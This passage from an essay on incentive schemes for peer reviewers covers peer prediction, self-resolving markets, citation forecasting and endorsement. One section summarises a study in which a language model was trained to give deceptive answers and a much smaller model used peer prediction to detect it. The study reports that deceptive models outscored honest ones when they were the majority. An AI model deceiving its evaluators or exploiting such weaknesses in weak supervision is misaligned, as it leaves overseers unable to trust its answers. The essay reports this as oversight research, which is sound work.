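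The organiser also needs an evaluator who can recognise a fatal error. If the evaluator misses the mistake Ann found, the check penalises her just as Ben's report did. Checking every paper on which one reviewer dissents would help Ann if the evaluator were good enough. But checking only those papers would never catch a group of reviewers who all report length, so some of the checks should be random.

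A few checks can also influence many reviewers. Gao and colleagues describe a design by de Alfaro and colleagues that arranges students in layers. Teachers check the top layer, and students in each lower layer earn rewards for agreeing with the layer above. If the top students are honest, the next layer has a reason to be honest too, and so on down. This works only if students know which layer they are in.

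### Paying for what hurried reviewers miss

Another approach also relies on experts knowing what other people will get wrong, as in the Philadelphia example. Kong and Schoenebeck give the example of the question "Which US state is closest to Africa?" Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. Experts can predict that others will say Florida, but people who believe it's Florida have no reason to expect anyone to say Maine.

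Kong and Schoenebeck assume that reviewers who have more expertise or put in more effort know what those with less would say. Under their scheme, reviewers can report signals that take little effort to get, as well as their opinion of the quality. The organiser then pays for the information each level of effort adds beyond the levels below it.

Total information hardly distinguishes reviewers who judge an essay's quality from those who stop at the writing. Using Shannon's mutual information, Kong and Schoenebeck calculate that a reviewer who judges all three features of the essay (length, writing and quality) shares 0.9305 units of information with a colleague who does the same. A reviewer who stops at the writing shares 0.9190, only about 1% less. But if the organiser counts only what each reviewer reveals about the colleague's quality signal, beyond what the colleague's writing and length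 signals already reveal, the figures are 0.0115 and 0.0041, so the reviewer who judges quality earns 2.8 times as much.

The organiser could group the essays by the low-effort signals, length and writing quality, and apply the 2013 payment within each group. Suppose one group contains only long essays that Ben found well written, and Ben honestly reports their quality. Ann then averages 0.062 points by reporting her quality signal, 0.035 by reporting her writing signal, and nothing by reporting length. This reverses the order in the earlier table. Kong and Schoenebeck suggest that the organiser could get the low-effort signals from people who have only 15 seconds to grade each essay, or from software.

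The scheme can also help an organiser find the experts. Kong and Schoenebeck calculate weights for the three features that would pay 5 units for judging quality, just enough to cover the effort of the two low-cost reviewers. Stopping at the writing would pay 1.86, which doesn't cover anyone's effort. The two low-cost reviewers would therefore judge quality and the other eight would do best to stay out, without the organiser knowing who was who. However, the weight on quality would have to be about 760 times the weight on writing, so small errors in estimating what quality adds could change reviewers' pay a lot.

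The scheme needs at least two reviewers who judge quality, because it pays each of them according to the other's report. If only Ann can find the mistake, the organiser has no report to compare with hers. The scheme also fails if the less expert reviewers coordinate on something that experts wouldn't think to look at, such as the third letter of the third word. Kong and Schoenebeck had not tested the scheme on people.

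Kong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior*, did test the assumption behind it. They asked university students how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around a circle with three times its radius. The most popular answer was 3, which 134 students gave. Only 16 gave the correct answer, 4. Each student also named an answer that other people might give, which is easier than predicting what percentage of people will give each answer, as the surprisingly popular method requires.

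Kong and colleagues then ranked the answers so that, as far as possible, the answers people expected from others ranked below their own. The correct answer, 4, came first, because people who see why it is right can often see why others would say 3. On another question, the method picked a correct answer with 3 supporters over a wrong one with 74. Across four studies, the top-ranked answers were correct much more often than the most popular ones.

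An editor could similarly ask reviewers what a colleague in a hurry would say about a paper. Cranks would be a problem here too. If one student had answered 7 and predicted that others would say 4, the ranking rule alone could have ranked 7 first.

### Letting later reviewers settle the score

Ann's chances improve if other reviewers can see her opinion before they give their own. In a prediction market, people take turns updating a shared forecast, and the organiser normally pays them once the outcome is known. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) presents a version in which the organiser can pay them without ever knowing the outcome.

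Reviewers arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and state the probability that the paper is sound. After each forecast, the organiser closes the market with a small fixed probability. The last few reviewers get a flat fee. The organiser pays everyone else for moving the forecast closer to the final one. If a reviewer changes the forecast from a to b and the final forecast is r, the payment is

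r × log(b ÷ a) + (1 − r) × log((1 − b) ÷ (1 − a))

Suppose the forecast is 0.8 when Ann arrives, and she lowers it to 0.1. If the later reviewers believe her and the market closes at 0.05, she earns 1.32 points. If they ignore her and the forecast goes back to 0.8, she loses 1.36. She gains points if the final forecast is below about 0.42. She therefore needs later reviewers to take her forecast seriously, though none of them has to find the mistake independently.

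The final reviewer's forecast can be used in place of the truth because that reviewer has seen more information than anyone before them. But a reviewer just before the end could gain by exaggerating, since this might push the final forecast toward certainty, and two confident forecasts that agree earn more than two uncertain ones. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore place several more reviewers between each scored reviewer and the end. Each reviewer's influence fades as more independent opinions arrive, until honesty is the best choice if everyone else is honest. Because the ending is random, nobody knows in advance whether they will get the flat fee, so everyone has a reason to forecast carefully.

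If every reviewer repeats the same forecast, none of them improves on it, so the scored reviewers earn nothing. This makes the uninformative equilibrium less attractive than it was under the 2005 method.

The market needs far more reviewers than most papers get. With the essay's quality signals, the formula in Srinivasan and colleagues' proof requires at least six reviewers to follow each one the organiser scores. If the organiser closed the market with probability 1/9 after each forecast, a paper would get nine reviewers on average, and a reviewer would receive the flat fee about half the time.

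More reviewers help only if they make different mistakes. The proof assumes that reviewers' signals are independent given the paper's true quality. If the same polished writing misleads several reviewers, this assumption fails, and the final forecast may be just as wrong as the early ones. Srinivasan and colleagues also leave open what happens when getting a signal takes effort, and they had not yet tested the market on people.

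Another weakness is that a forecast of 0.1 doesn't show later reviewers where the mistake is. *Evidence Markets* (2026) describes this as a general limitation of prediction markets, which reveal people's beliefs but not their reasons. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a market in which experts trade play money and explain their views in a chat. The winning side is drawn at random, with a probability equal to its final price. The paper argues that traders could easily reach an equilibrium in which they share what they know, although part of the argument is informal. Ann could use the chat to point to the line with the mistake, so that later reviewers could check it.

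### Language models judged by weaker ones

Organisers who know less than their reviewers have a similar problem to developers evaluating a language model more capable than any judge they trust. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tests whether peer prediction can help.

In their method, several models answer a question. A weaker model, the predictor, then scores each answer as described earlier for written reviews, by how much it raises the log probability of another model's answer. In one example, a misleading answer about the rules of evidence in court lowered the log probability from −309.0 to −325.4, so the model that wrote it lost 16.4 points.

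Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy from 50.8% to between 34.2% and 43.1%, depending on how long they trained it. Then, without using the correct answers, they trained it to prefer answers that scored well with a predictor about 60 times smaller. Its accuracy rose to between 43.2% and 47.7%, recovering roughly 50% to 60% of the loss. Asking the small model to grade the answers directly worked less well, and so did using a 7-billion-parameter grader.

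Peer prediction also detected deception by much stronger models well. Direct grading did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the grader's size, whereas peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak predictor has to rely more on the answer it reads, so honest and deceptive answers differ more in their effects.

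Results for individual answers were less consistent. The honest copy of a model scored higher than the deceptive copy on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy.

The method's results also depended on how many models in the group were deceptive. In one test with four models, the deceptive ones outscored the honest ones when they made up at least half the group. Honest models did better in a similar test with a smaller predictor, but the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

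These results suggest that an editor could sometimes detect misleading reviews without being able to judge the papers. They are weaker evidence about whether people would review more carefully, because the models did not have to decide whether reading was worth the effort. Most of the experiments also used models that had been told or trained to deceive, whereas Ann's colleagues are honest but have all missed the same mistake. The general knowledge questions may be the closest comparison to Ann's case, because many people share the same misconceptions about such facts. The scores were most misleading on those questions.

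## Reputation from predicting later demand

Under demand prediction, reviewers' reputations depend on how well they forecast how much later users will cite, download or buy a paper. Those users may discover a mistake that every reviewer missed, which comparing the reviewers' reports would not reveal.

### What the organiser has to decide

The earlier example, in which a reviewer forecasts whether a paper will get at least twenty citations in two years, doesn't specify which database to use or when counting starts. The organiser has to choose both, and both affect the result. Databases differ in which citations they count. Schroter, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of editors' abilities to predict the citation potential of research manuscripts*, counted citations in the calendar year of publication and the year after, which gives a paper from January almost a year longer to collect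 citations than one from December.

The organiser also has to decide whether to adjust for topic, because papers in large fields collect more citations. Teplitskiy (2016), in *Judgments of Scientific Quality and Their Effects on Published Knowledge*, divided the citations of each of 167 *American Sociological Review* articles by the average for articles on the same topics. The correlation between the adjusted and unadjusted figures was only 0.13, so a reviewer could forecast one well and the other badly.

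Asking for a number of citations instead of a probability also lets a few highly cited papers dominate a reviewer's score. One of the 167 articles had 1,204 citations. A reviewer who had forecast 50 would have a squared error of more than 1.3 million, which is more than the total for being off by 80 on each of 200 other articles. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reduces the influence of such papers by using the logarithm of one plus the number of citations.

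One complete set of rules might be:

- Demand is the number of citations in a named database 24 months after the paper appears online.
- Reviewers forecast the probability that the paper will be in the most cited quarter of papers on its topic from the same month.
- Each forecast earns its quadratic score minus the score of a constant forecast of 0.25.
- A reviewer's reputation is the average of these differences over every paper the organiser assigned to them at least 24 months ago.

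A reviewer who forecasts 0.6 gains 0.40 points if the paper reaches the top quarter and loses 0.30 if it doesn't. A reviewer who always forecasts 0.25 stays at zero. Subtracting the constant forecast's score keeps the rule proper, because reviewers can't affect the amount subtracted. The average has to cover all assigned papers, or reviewers could improve their reputations by forecasting only the easy ones.

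### Two early proposals

In *Peer Review*, a post on the Bayesian Investor Blog, Peter (2007) proposed a simpler scheme. Anyone could review a registered paper anonymously. A reviewer's reputation would rise if a paper they praised became widely cited, or if a journal retracted a paper they criticised. Retractions would count for more because they are rare. A random delay before each update would stop people from identifying reviewers by matching changes in reputation to new citations. Peter hoped universities would consider the scores in tenure decisions.

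Reviewers in this scheme give a verdict without a probability, so their verdict depends on the relative rewards for praise and criticism. Suppose a reviewer earns 1 point for praising a paper that becomes widely cited and 100 for criticising one that is later retracted. The reviewer finds a serious flaw in a paper but thinks there is only a 1 in 500 chance that the journal will retract it. Criticising the paper earns 0.2 points on average, so praising it earns more if it has more than a 20% chance of becoming widely cited. The post mentions only increases in reputation. Without a penalty for praising papers that nobody cites, reviewers could build a reputation by praising everything famous authors write.

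de Alfaro and Faella (2017), in *TrueReview*, proposed a system in which people rate papers after publication, and each rating earns a bonus that depends on the ratings other people give later:

bonus = (average later rating − average earlier rating)² × f

The factor f is 1 if the reviewer's rating equals the average later rating, and falls towards 0 as the difference between them grows. Suppose a paper's ratings average 4 out of 10, a reviewer gives it a 7, and later ratings also average 7. The reviewer earns 9 points. Someone who gives it a 7 after the average has reached 7 earns nothing. The bonus therefore encourages people to look for papers that others have misjudged.

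TrueReview scores reviewers against other reviewers, so it has an uninformative equilibrium, as peer prediction does. De Alfaro and Faella also acknowledge that it can't distinguish good papers from papers that only seem good to all reviewers. Citations and sales don't fully solve this problem, but they at least include the reactions of people who had to use the work.

Their simulations show why the organiser should assign the papers. The 1,000 simulated reviewers chose among 1,000 papers and could see earlier ratings. When the reward depended only on accuracy, reviewers crowded onto papers that already had many ratings, because those were the easiest to predict, and about 700 papers got no reviews. The full bonus spread reviews much more evenly. But after five reviews each, the correlation between reviewers' competence and reputation was only 0.16 under the best version of the bonus, compared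 with 0.32 when only accuracy counted.

### Forecasting demand for the essay

Suppose the essay from earlier sections goes on sale. The chance of high demand depends on its quality and its writing:

| | Good writing | Bad writing |
|---|---|---|
| Good quality | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Bad quality | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Good quality raises the chance of high demand by 0.2, and good writing raises it by 0.4. Because quality and writing usually go together, a well-written essay has a 0.76 chance of high demand overall and a badly written one has a 0.24 chance. A writing signal is right 90% of the time, so a reviewer with a favourable one should forecast

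0.9 × 0.76 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.708

If a reviewer forecasts what they believe, the squared error they expect is the forecast multiplied by 1 minus the forecast, or 0.207 here. The same calculation for the other signals gives:

| Signals the reviewer uses | Expected squared error | Improvement over no signals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 0 |
| Quality only | 0.242 | 0.008 |
| Writing only | 0.207 | 0.043 |
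| Quality and writing | 0.204 | 0.046 |

A reviewer who skims the essay for its writing gets about 95% of the improvement that a careful reader gets. Judging the quality as well reduces the forecast error by only a further 0.0024. If the extra reading takes $20 worth of effort, the organiser must offer more than $8,300 per point to make it worthwhile, compared with $500 in the original citation example. The organiser would also need more than a thousand forecasts to reliably tell careful readers from skimmers, even if both forecast the same essays.

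Even if we swap the 0.6 and the 0.4, so that buyers care more about quality than writing, a skimmer who starts judging quality reduces the error by only 0.005. This is because the writing is easier to see and is already a good guide to the quality, as it was when reviewers compared their reports with each other's. Demand prediction should work better where reviewers can see quality clearly and buyers react strongly to it. For example, a tester who can tell that a program deletes its users' files has good reason to forecast that people will stop using it.

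### Waiting for the figure

Under these rules, a reviewer who joins today has no reputation for at least two years, and may have stopped reviewing by then. Downloads and sales arrive sooner than citations, but someone can download a paper because of its title, before learning anything about its quality.

Another option is to estimate the eventual figure early, so that an organiser who cares about influence after ten years may not have to wait that long. According to *High-Ranked Social Science Journal Articles Can Be Identified from Early Citation Information*, citations in the first few years predict later ones even in the social sciences, where people usually assume that citations build up too slowly to be useful.

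A formula can estimate an article's later citations even sooner. *Prediction of citation counts for clinical articles at two years* covers 1,274 articles from 105 journals and uses 20 features of the articles and journals, including ratings of clinical relevance and newsworthiness. All 20 were available within three weeks of publication. According to *Bibliometrics of systematic reviews*, the formula accounted for 60% of the variation in citations two years later.

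An organiser could use such a formula to score reviewers after three weeks, but reviewers would then have a reason to predict the formula's output. A reviewer who found a mistake that the formula couldn't detect would lose points for taking it into account. It makes more sense to wait for the real figure and use the formula in place of the constant forecast of 0.25. Reviewers would then earn a good reputation only if they knew something about demand that the formula did not include.

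### Reviews that create the demand they forecast

Unlike weather forecasters, reviewers can influence the outcome they predict, so even a proper scoring rule gives them a reason to make that outcome more predictable. Suppose a reviewer thinks that a paper has a 0.5 chance of high demand, and that an enthusiastic public review would raise this to 0.7. If the reviewer publishes nothing and forecasts 0.5, the quadratic score is 0.75. If the reviewer publishes the enthusiastic review and forecasts 0.7, the expected score is 0.79. A hostile review that lowered the chance to 0.3, with a forecast of 0.3, would have the same expected score.

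*A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues took more than 100,000 online comments and randomly gave some of them an extra positive or negative vote as soon as they appeared. A positive vote made later users more likely to vote for the comment. A negative vote led to more negative votes but also more positive ones, and had no significant overall effect. If readers of reviews behave the same way, reviewers can raise demand with false praise more easily than they can lower it with false criticism.

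*Leading the Herd Astray* used a stronger manipulation in an experiment with 12,207 people, who could listen to and download unknown songs on a website. The researchers reversed the songs' apparent popularity, so that the least popular seemed the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

The same problem affects TrueReview. De Alfaro and Faella prove that honest rating is an equilibrium even when reviewers can see earlier ratings, but in the proof they treat the first part of the bonus as fixed once a reviewer has chosen a paper. It isn't fixed if later reviewers take earlier ratings into account, as de Alfaro and Faella assume they do.

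For example, suppose a new paper starts with a default rating of 0, and two reviewers both think it deserves a 5. The second reviewer reports the average of their own opinion and the first reviewer's rating. If the first reviewer honestly gives a 5, the second also gives a 5, and the first earns 25 points. If the first reviewer gives a 7, the second gives a 6, which raises the first part of the bonus to 36, while the first reviewer's squared error is only 1. Under one setting that de Alfaro and Faella simulated, even a squared error of 25 leaves about 94% of the bonus, so exaggerating would earn at least 33 points.

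An organiser can reduce this incentive by keeping forecasts secret until the figure is known, though a public review may reveal its author's forecast. A stronger remedy is to hide a random sample of reviews from readers, without telling reviewers in advance which ones, and score reviewers only on the papers those reviews cover. Readers would lose some useful reviews, and reviewers would build their reputations more slowly.

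Journals usually keep reviews private anyway. But their reviewers still influence demand by helping to decide which papers the journal publishes.

### Papers that the journal rejects

If a journal rejects a paper, nobody can see how much demand it would have had there, so reviewers have a way to avoid difficult forecasts. Suppose a journal has room for one of two papers and will publish whichever has the higher forecast. A reviewer thinks paper A has a 0.6 chance of high demand and paper B has a 0.1 chance.

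If the reviewer is honest, the journal publishes A, and the reviewer expects a score of 0.76. If the reviewer falsely reports that A has no chance, the journal publishes B. B's failure is easier to predict, so the reviewer expects a score of 0.91. The journal has published the worse paper and will never find out that the forecast for A was false.

Designers of decision markets have the same problem. In these markets, people trade on forecasts of what would happen under different choices, and the organiser uses the prices to choose. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, used a decision market to decide which experiments to repeat.

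The standard remedy is to sometimes accept work at random. Suppose the journal publishes the paper with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other paper 10% of the time. It then divides the reviewer's score for the published paper by that paper's chance of being published. The journal scores the forecast for the less favoured paper only a tenth of the time, but multiplies that score by ten. On average, each forecast therefore earns its ordinary quadratic score, whichever paper the journal prefers. The honest reviewer now expects 0.76 + 0.91 = 1.67 points, while the dishonest one expects 0.40 + 0.91 = 1.31.

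Random acceptance requires the journal to publish some papers that its editors believe are bad. Publishing fewer of them makes the scores noisier. If the journal publishes one in fifty of the papers it would otherwise reject, it has to multiply the scores for those papers by fifty, and a reviewer's reputation could depend mainly on one or two of them. An online shop can randomize more easily, by showing a few unpromising products to a small share of its visitors.

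Some organisers have accepted work they would normally reject, for other reasons. At NeurIPS in 2014, two committees separately reviewed the same 166 papers, and the conference accepted any paper that either committee wanted. It therefore accepted 43 papers that one committee had rejected, so an organiser could have scored that committee's forecasts for those papers. Teplitskiy describes a 2009 case in which extra government money allowed the US National Institutes of Health to fund proposals it had initially rejected. These proposals produced 6.8% fewer citations per month than those it had funded initially.

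An organiser can also look for rejected papers elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence found 680 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014. Schroter and colleagues followed 534 manuscripts that editors at *The BMJ*, a medical journal, had considered at meetings. Journals eventually published 505 of them in full, including 219 in *The BMJ*. Those that *The BMJ* accepted had a median of 12 citations and those it rejected had 7. But some of this difference may come from the journal's prestige, so we can't tell from these figures how many citations the rejected papers would have received in *The BMJ*.

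### Fame, fashion and luck

Readers often choose a paper because they know the author's name or because its topic is popular, so a reviewer who recognises either can forecast demand without reading further. Card and DellaVigna (2020), in *What Do Editors Maximize?*, matched submissions at four leading economics journals to their citations. They found that papers by authors with more publications received more citations than other papers with similar reviewer recommendations. This could mean that reviewers hold these authors to a higher standard, or that fame attracts citations the papers don't deserve.

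Fame doesn't always have a clear effect. In the sociology articles that Teplitskiy studied, the prestige of the first author's institution did not predict more citations, but the number of authors did. Each additional author was associated with an increase of about three quarters of the average citation count for the topic, perhaps because papers with more authors have more colleagues and students who know about them.

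The organiser can hide authors' names from reviewers, though reviewers can often find them by searching for the paper online. The organiser can also include the authors' past citations and the number of authors in the formula whose predictions reviewers have to beat. Comparing papers only with others on the same topic keeps reviewers from gaining by favouring topics that are already fashionable. A reviewer who correctly predicts that a topic is about to become fashionable would still gain, and whether they should depends on what the organiser means by quality.

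Luck is harder to remove. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others also saw how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided the second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

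In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among people who saw no counts. The same song could also succeed in one world and fail in another, even though the participants were similar. The best songs, judged by the choices of people who saw no counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. When the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity, which made the counts more noticeable, success became even less predictable.

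No forecaster could have predicted these differences between worlds, however well they knew the songs. *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme et al., 2012) reanalysed the data and found that other people's choices affected which songs participants listened to, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it.

The experiment also suggests a better way to measure demand. A shop or an online archive could hide popularity figures from a random sample of visitors, show them the items in random order, and score reviewers only on how well they predicted those visitors' choices. Early luck would then affect measured demand less. Journals can't do this with citations, because authors learn about papers from each other.

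### Do reviewers' opinions predict demand?

Most studies of this question compare demand with ordinary reviews, in which reviewers were judging a paper, not forecasting its popularity. At NeurIPS 2014, reviewers scored each paper's quality from 1 to 10, indicated whether it could have a major impact, and rated their confidence in the review. Cortes and Lawrence compared these answers with the papers' citations about seven years later.

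| Reviewers' answer | Papers | Correlation with citations |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 414 accepted | 0.05 |
| Possible major impact | 414 accepted | 0.16 |
| Confidence in the review | 414 accepted | 0.25 |
| Quality | 680 rejected but found elsewhere | 0.22 |

For accepted papers, the correlation with quality scores was too small to distinguish from zero. This is partly because the conference had already rejected most low-scoring papers, which makes any relation harder to see. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones, but the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Srinivasan and Morgenstern read the results more favourably, as evidence that reviewers' scores predict long-term impact better than chance.

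The question about impact was the closest to a demand forecast, and reviewers' answers to it had a weak but real relation to citations. Their confidence predicted citations better. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, and that these papers also get more citations. That would resemble the essay example, where writing predicts demand better than quality does. But the confidence scale also covered how well reviewers knew the relevant literature, and they may know more about popular topics, where papers also get more citations.

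Teplitskiy's study, part of which he wrote with Von Bakanic, found no relation between reviewers' final recommendations for articles published between 1978 and 1982 and the articles' citations over the next 32 years. The correlation was −0.05 before adjusting for topic and 0.04 after. The 18 articles that all reviewers had accepted in the first round were not cited noticeably more than the others.

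The reviews help to explain this. Reviewers never mentioned citations, and wrote mostly about whether the articles' arguments were sound. Some may have left it to the editor to decide whether an article was interesting. Nobody had asked them to forecast demand, so they did not fail at it. The result still counts against demand prediction, because it suggests that judging an argument well did little to help anyone predict which published articles would become popular. An organiser who scored these reviewers on citations would have learned little about how well they judged soundness.

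Studies of other journals and funders disagree. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* reports only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation at a German medical journal, but mentions a chemistry journal where editors' decisions were substantially related to later citations. It also notes that reviewers often see an early version of a paper, which may change a lot before publication. An organiser could therefore ask for a new forecast after the last revision.

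Reviewers' judgements generally predict citations better when a study covers a wider range of work. Card and DellaVigna included papers that the journals rejected, and found that reviewers' recommendations strongly predicted citations. Teplitskiy describes a study by Li and Agha of 137,215 grants from the National Institutes of Health, in which grants with review scores one standard deviation better led to publications with 17% more citations. An organiser may therefore learn more from forecasts of a mixed set of submissions than from forecasts of the few that reach the final round.

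### Editors who made explicit forecasts

In a more direct test by Schroter and colleagues, ten editors at *The BMJ* independently predicted whether manuscripts would get no citations, fewer than the journal's average, about the average (10 to 17), or more. They made their predictions in 2015 and 2016, before discussing the manuscripts.

On average, the editors chose the right category 43% of the time, and the best editor did so 52% of the time. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.01 to 0.19. Combining their opinions did not help much, as at least half of the editors were right on only 32% of the manuscripts. They more often gave low ratings to papers that became highly cited than high ratings to papers that did not.

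These results look even worse compared with a simple rule of predicting "below average" for every paper. About 55% of the papers got fewer than ten citations. Some of those had no citations and belonged to a separate category, so an editor using this rule would probably have been right about half the time.

Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, defended the editors in The Scholarly Kitchen (2022). *The BMJ* rejects more than 80% of submissions without sending them to reviewers, and only about a tenth reach the editors' meeting. The papers that reach it are probably much more alike than the full set of submissions, and harder to tell apart. Davis also argued that the researchers had no good reason to expect editors to be right at least half the time, and that the editors' predictions tended to rise with the actual citations. Finally, citation potential plays no part in the journal's decisions,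 so the editors had little practice in judging it.

Davis is right that an editor who chooses the wrong category may still know something useful. An editor who thinks a paper has a 40% chance of getting more than 17 citations, when only 24% of papers do, has useful information but may still sensibly predict fewer than ten. A probability forecast would have recorded that information. The study shows that experienced editors don't automatically forecast citations well. But it didn't reward accuracy or tell editors how their earlier predictions had turned out, so we don't know how much they could improve with rewards and feedback.

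### People who find hits early

An organiser may be able to identify good forecasters without asking anyone for a forecast. Medo (2015), in *Identification and modeling of discoverers in online social systems*, looked at records of which items people chose online and when. A small share of users, whom Medo calls discoverers, repeatedly chose items long before those items became popular. Once these users were identified, their choices helped predict which new items would succeed. Medo argues that discoverers differ from opinion leaders, whose choices cause other people to follow.

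With enough users, some will look like discoverers by luck. If each person makes ten early choices, and each choice has a 1% chance of becoming a hit, about 11 people in 100,000 would find three or more hits without any skill. The better test is whether the same people keep finding hits after the organiser has identified them.

A journal or an online archive could keep similar records of which readers save or cite papers before other people notice them. Readers would do no extra work, and an archive that accepts every paper would also avoid the problem of rejected ones. But once these records affected reputations, readers could save hundreds of new papers in the hope that a few would become popular. The organiser would have to count the saved papers that did not become popular as well as those that did, and even then would know only that a reader could recognise what others would want.

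## How endorsement and demand prediction relate to peer prediction

In endorsement, peer prediction and demand prediction alike, a reviewer submits a report or forecast r, the organiser obtains a reference outcome z, and the reviewer earns an amount R(r, z). Suppose Ann recommends rejecting a paper because its proof contains an error. In peer prediction, z is the verdict Ben reaches by reading the paper himself. In demand prediction, z is whether the paper later receives enough citations. In endorsement, z is whether Ben approves of Ann's review after reading it.

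The Bayesian truth serum fits this form too, with other reviewers' verdicts and forecasts as its reference outcomes. The reference outcome doesn't have to involve a second person. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) scores a worker against its own repeated answers to the same task. This suits software, which an organiser can run many times from a fresh start, but Ann can't reread a paper as if she had never seen it.

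### When the peer reads the review first

Under the 2005 peer prediction method, Ann's report determines which forecast the organiser enters for her, but doesn't affect what Ben reports. In the version where reviewers report in turn and can see previous reports, Miller and colleagues assume that earlier reports don't change the signals later reviewers receive. Ben may therefore know Ann's verdict as long as he still reports what he found himself, whereas an endorser's job is to react to the review.

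The 2005 payment can reward lying if Ben sees Ann's verdict on the essay before giving his own. Suppose he copies a "good" verdict half the time and judges the essay himself in all other cases. If Ann has an unfavourable signal, an honest "bad" will match Ben's report 58% of the time, while a false "good" will match it 71% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.42). She expects 0.777 points from lying and 0.756 from honesty. Lying would have earned her only 0.731 if Ben had judged every essay independently.

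A proof that peer prediction is truthful therefore doesn't carry over to endorsement. Making the endorsement rule impartial doesn't help, because impartiality only stops Ben's endorsements from affecting his own chances and doesn't stop Ann from influencing Ben.

But this influence also makes endorsement useful. If Ben missed the error in the proof, his independent verdict will count against Ann, but if he reads her review, he can check the line she mentions and recognise his mistake.

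Endorsement rewards finding real errors more when endorsers check reviews more often, and it mostly rewards persuasion when claims are hard to check. Suppose Ben checks a quarter of the reviews he reads and endorses the rest if they sound convincing. He always endorses a convincing review that identifies a real error, and he endorses one that invents an error 75% of the time. If finding a real error takes Ann $20 more effort than inventing one, she will look for one only if an endorsement is worth more than $80 to her. If Ben checked every review, anything above $20 would be enough.

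Self-resolving markets are a compromise, since later reviewers see Ann's forecast but enough of them arrive before the end to dilute her influence.

### Three conditions on the reference outcome

A score against a reference outcome reveals how well a reviewer judges quality if:

- The outcome depends on quality.
- Given the work's true quality, the outcome's errors are unrelated to anything the reviewer sees.
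- The reviewer cannot influence the outcome.

Some dependence is essential. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* shows that if two of Ann's possible signals lead her to expect the same thing of Ben, no payment can deter her from misreporting, even if the organiser knows every relevant probability. All three kinds of outcome usually depend on quality, but sometimes only weakly. Among papers accepted at NeurIPS 2014, for example, reviewers' quality scores had almost no correlation with later citations.

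Comparing two reviewers also loses information, because both make mistakes. In the essay example, a signal that is right 70% of the time carries 0.082 nats of mutual information about quality, but two reviewers with such signals share only 0.013 nats with each other. Robertson uses the general result that independent reviewers share at most as much information as either of them has about the work.

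However, information about the work includes its length. Two reviewers who report only whether an essay is long share 0.693 units of information, the most that yes-or-no reports can share, even though they have learned nothing about its quality. Liu and Chen (2018) similarly point out in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* that a peer prediction score measures how a report correlates with other people's reports, not how good the report is.

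The condition on errors is the hardest to meet. Ben may be misled by the same polished writing that Ann sees. Buyers may also respond to it, as in the essay example, where writing affected demand more than quality did. Endorsers respond to a review's length, which Ann controls.

Averaging over more people reduces the mistakes they make separately, but not the ones they share. Lehmann describes several schemes that score people against a group's average or median forecast, and the results are encouraging. Karger and colleagues told some participants that they would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of a team with a proven record. These participants were more accurate than those with no incentive. Atanasov and colleagues studied forecasts of unlikely events and found that scoring against a combination of other people's forecasts improved accuracy about as much as scoring against actual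 outcomes.

The condition on influence is easier for an organiser to control. In peer prediction, it holds if reviewers report separately and don't communicate, but in demand prediction it fails whenever a public review or forecast changes what people read. McCarthy stated this condition explicitly in a 1956 paper on scoring forecasts, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*.

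If a reviewer's forecast can affect demand, a proper scoring rule can reward a forecast that the reviewer knows is wrong. Suppose Ann's forecast is public, and each 10 percentage points she adds to it raises the chance of high demand by 4 points. If she forecasts 60%, the chance is 60%, and her expected quadratic score is 0.760. If she forecasts 80%, the chance rises only to 68%, but her expected score rises to 0.768 because the outcome is more predictable.

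Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this can happen under any strictly proper rule. For yes-or-no outcomes, they can design rules under which the best-scoring forecast is as close to accurate as they like, provided the forecaster's influence is limited. They prove that this is impossible with three or more outcomes, such as low, medium and high demand.

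Besides keeping forecasts secret, the organiser could ask for separate forecasts of what will happen if the journal publishes the paper and if it doesn't. Boeken and colleagues show that this can make an accurate forecast possible where none existed, but that ordinary proper scoring rules still generally fail to reward accurate forecasts. The reviewer in the previous section who got the journal to publish the more predictable paper exploited this weakness.

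The table compares the three schemes in their basic forms.

| | Endorsement | Peer prediction | Demand prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference outcome | A peer's opinion of the review | A peer's own report on the work | Citations, downloads, sales or reuse |
| Does it depend on quality? | Yes, if endorsers check the reasons | Yes, if peers can judge quality | Yes, if users notice quality and care about it |
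| Are its errors unrelated to what the reviewer sees? | Rarely: length and tone sway endorsers | Only if peers don't share superficial signals | Rarely: polish and fame affect demand |
| Is it free of the reviewer's influence? | No | Yes, if peers report separately | Only if reviews affect neither readers nor acceptance |
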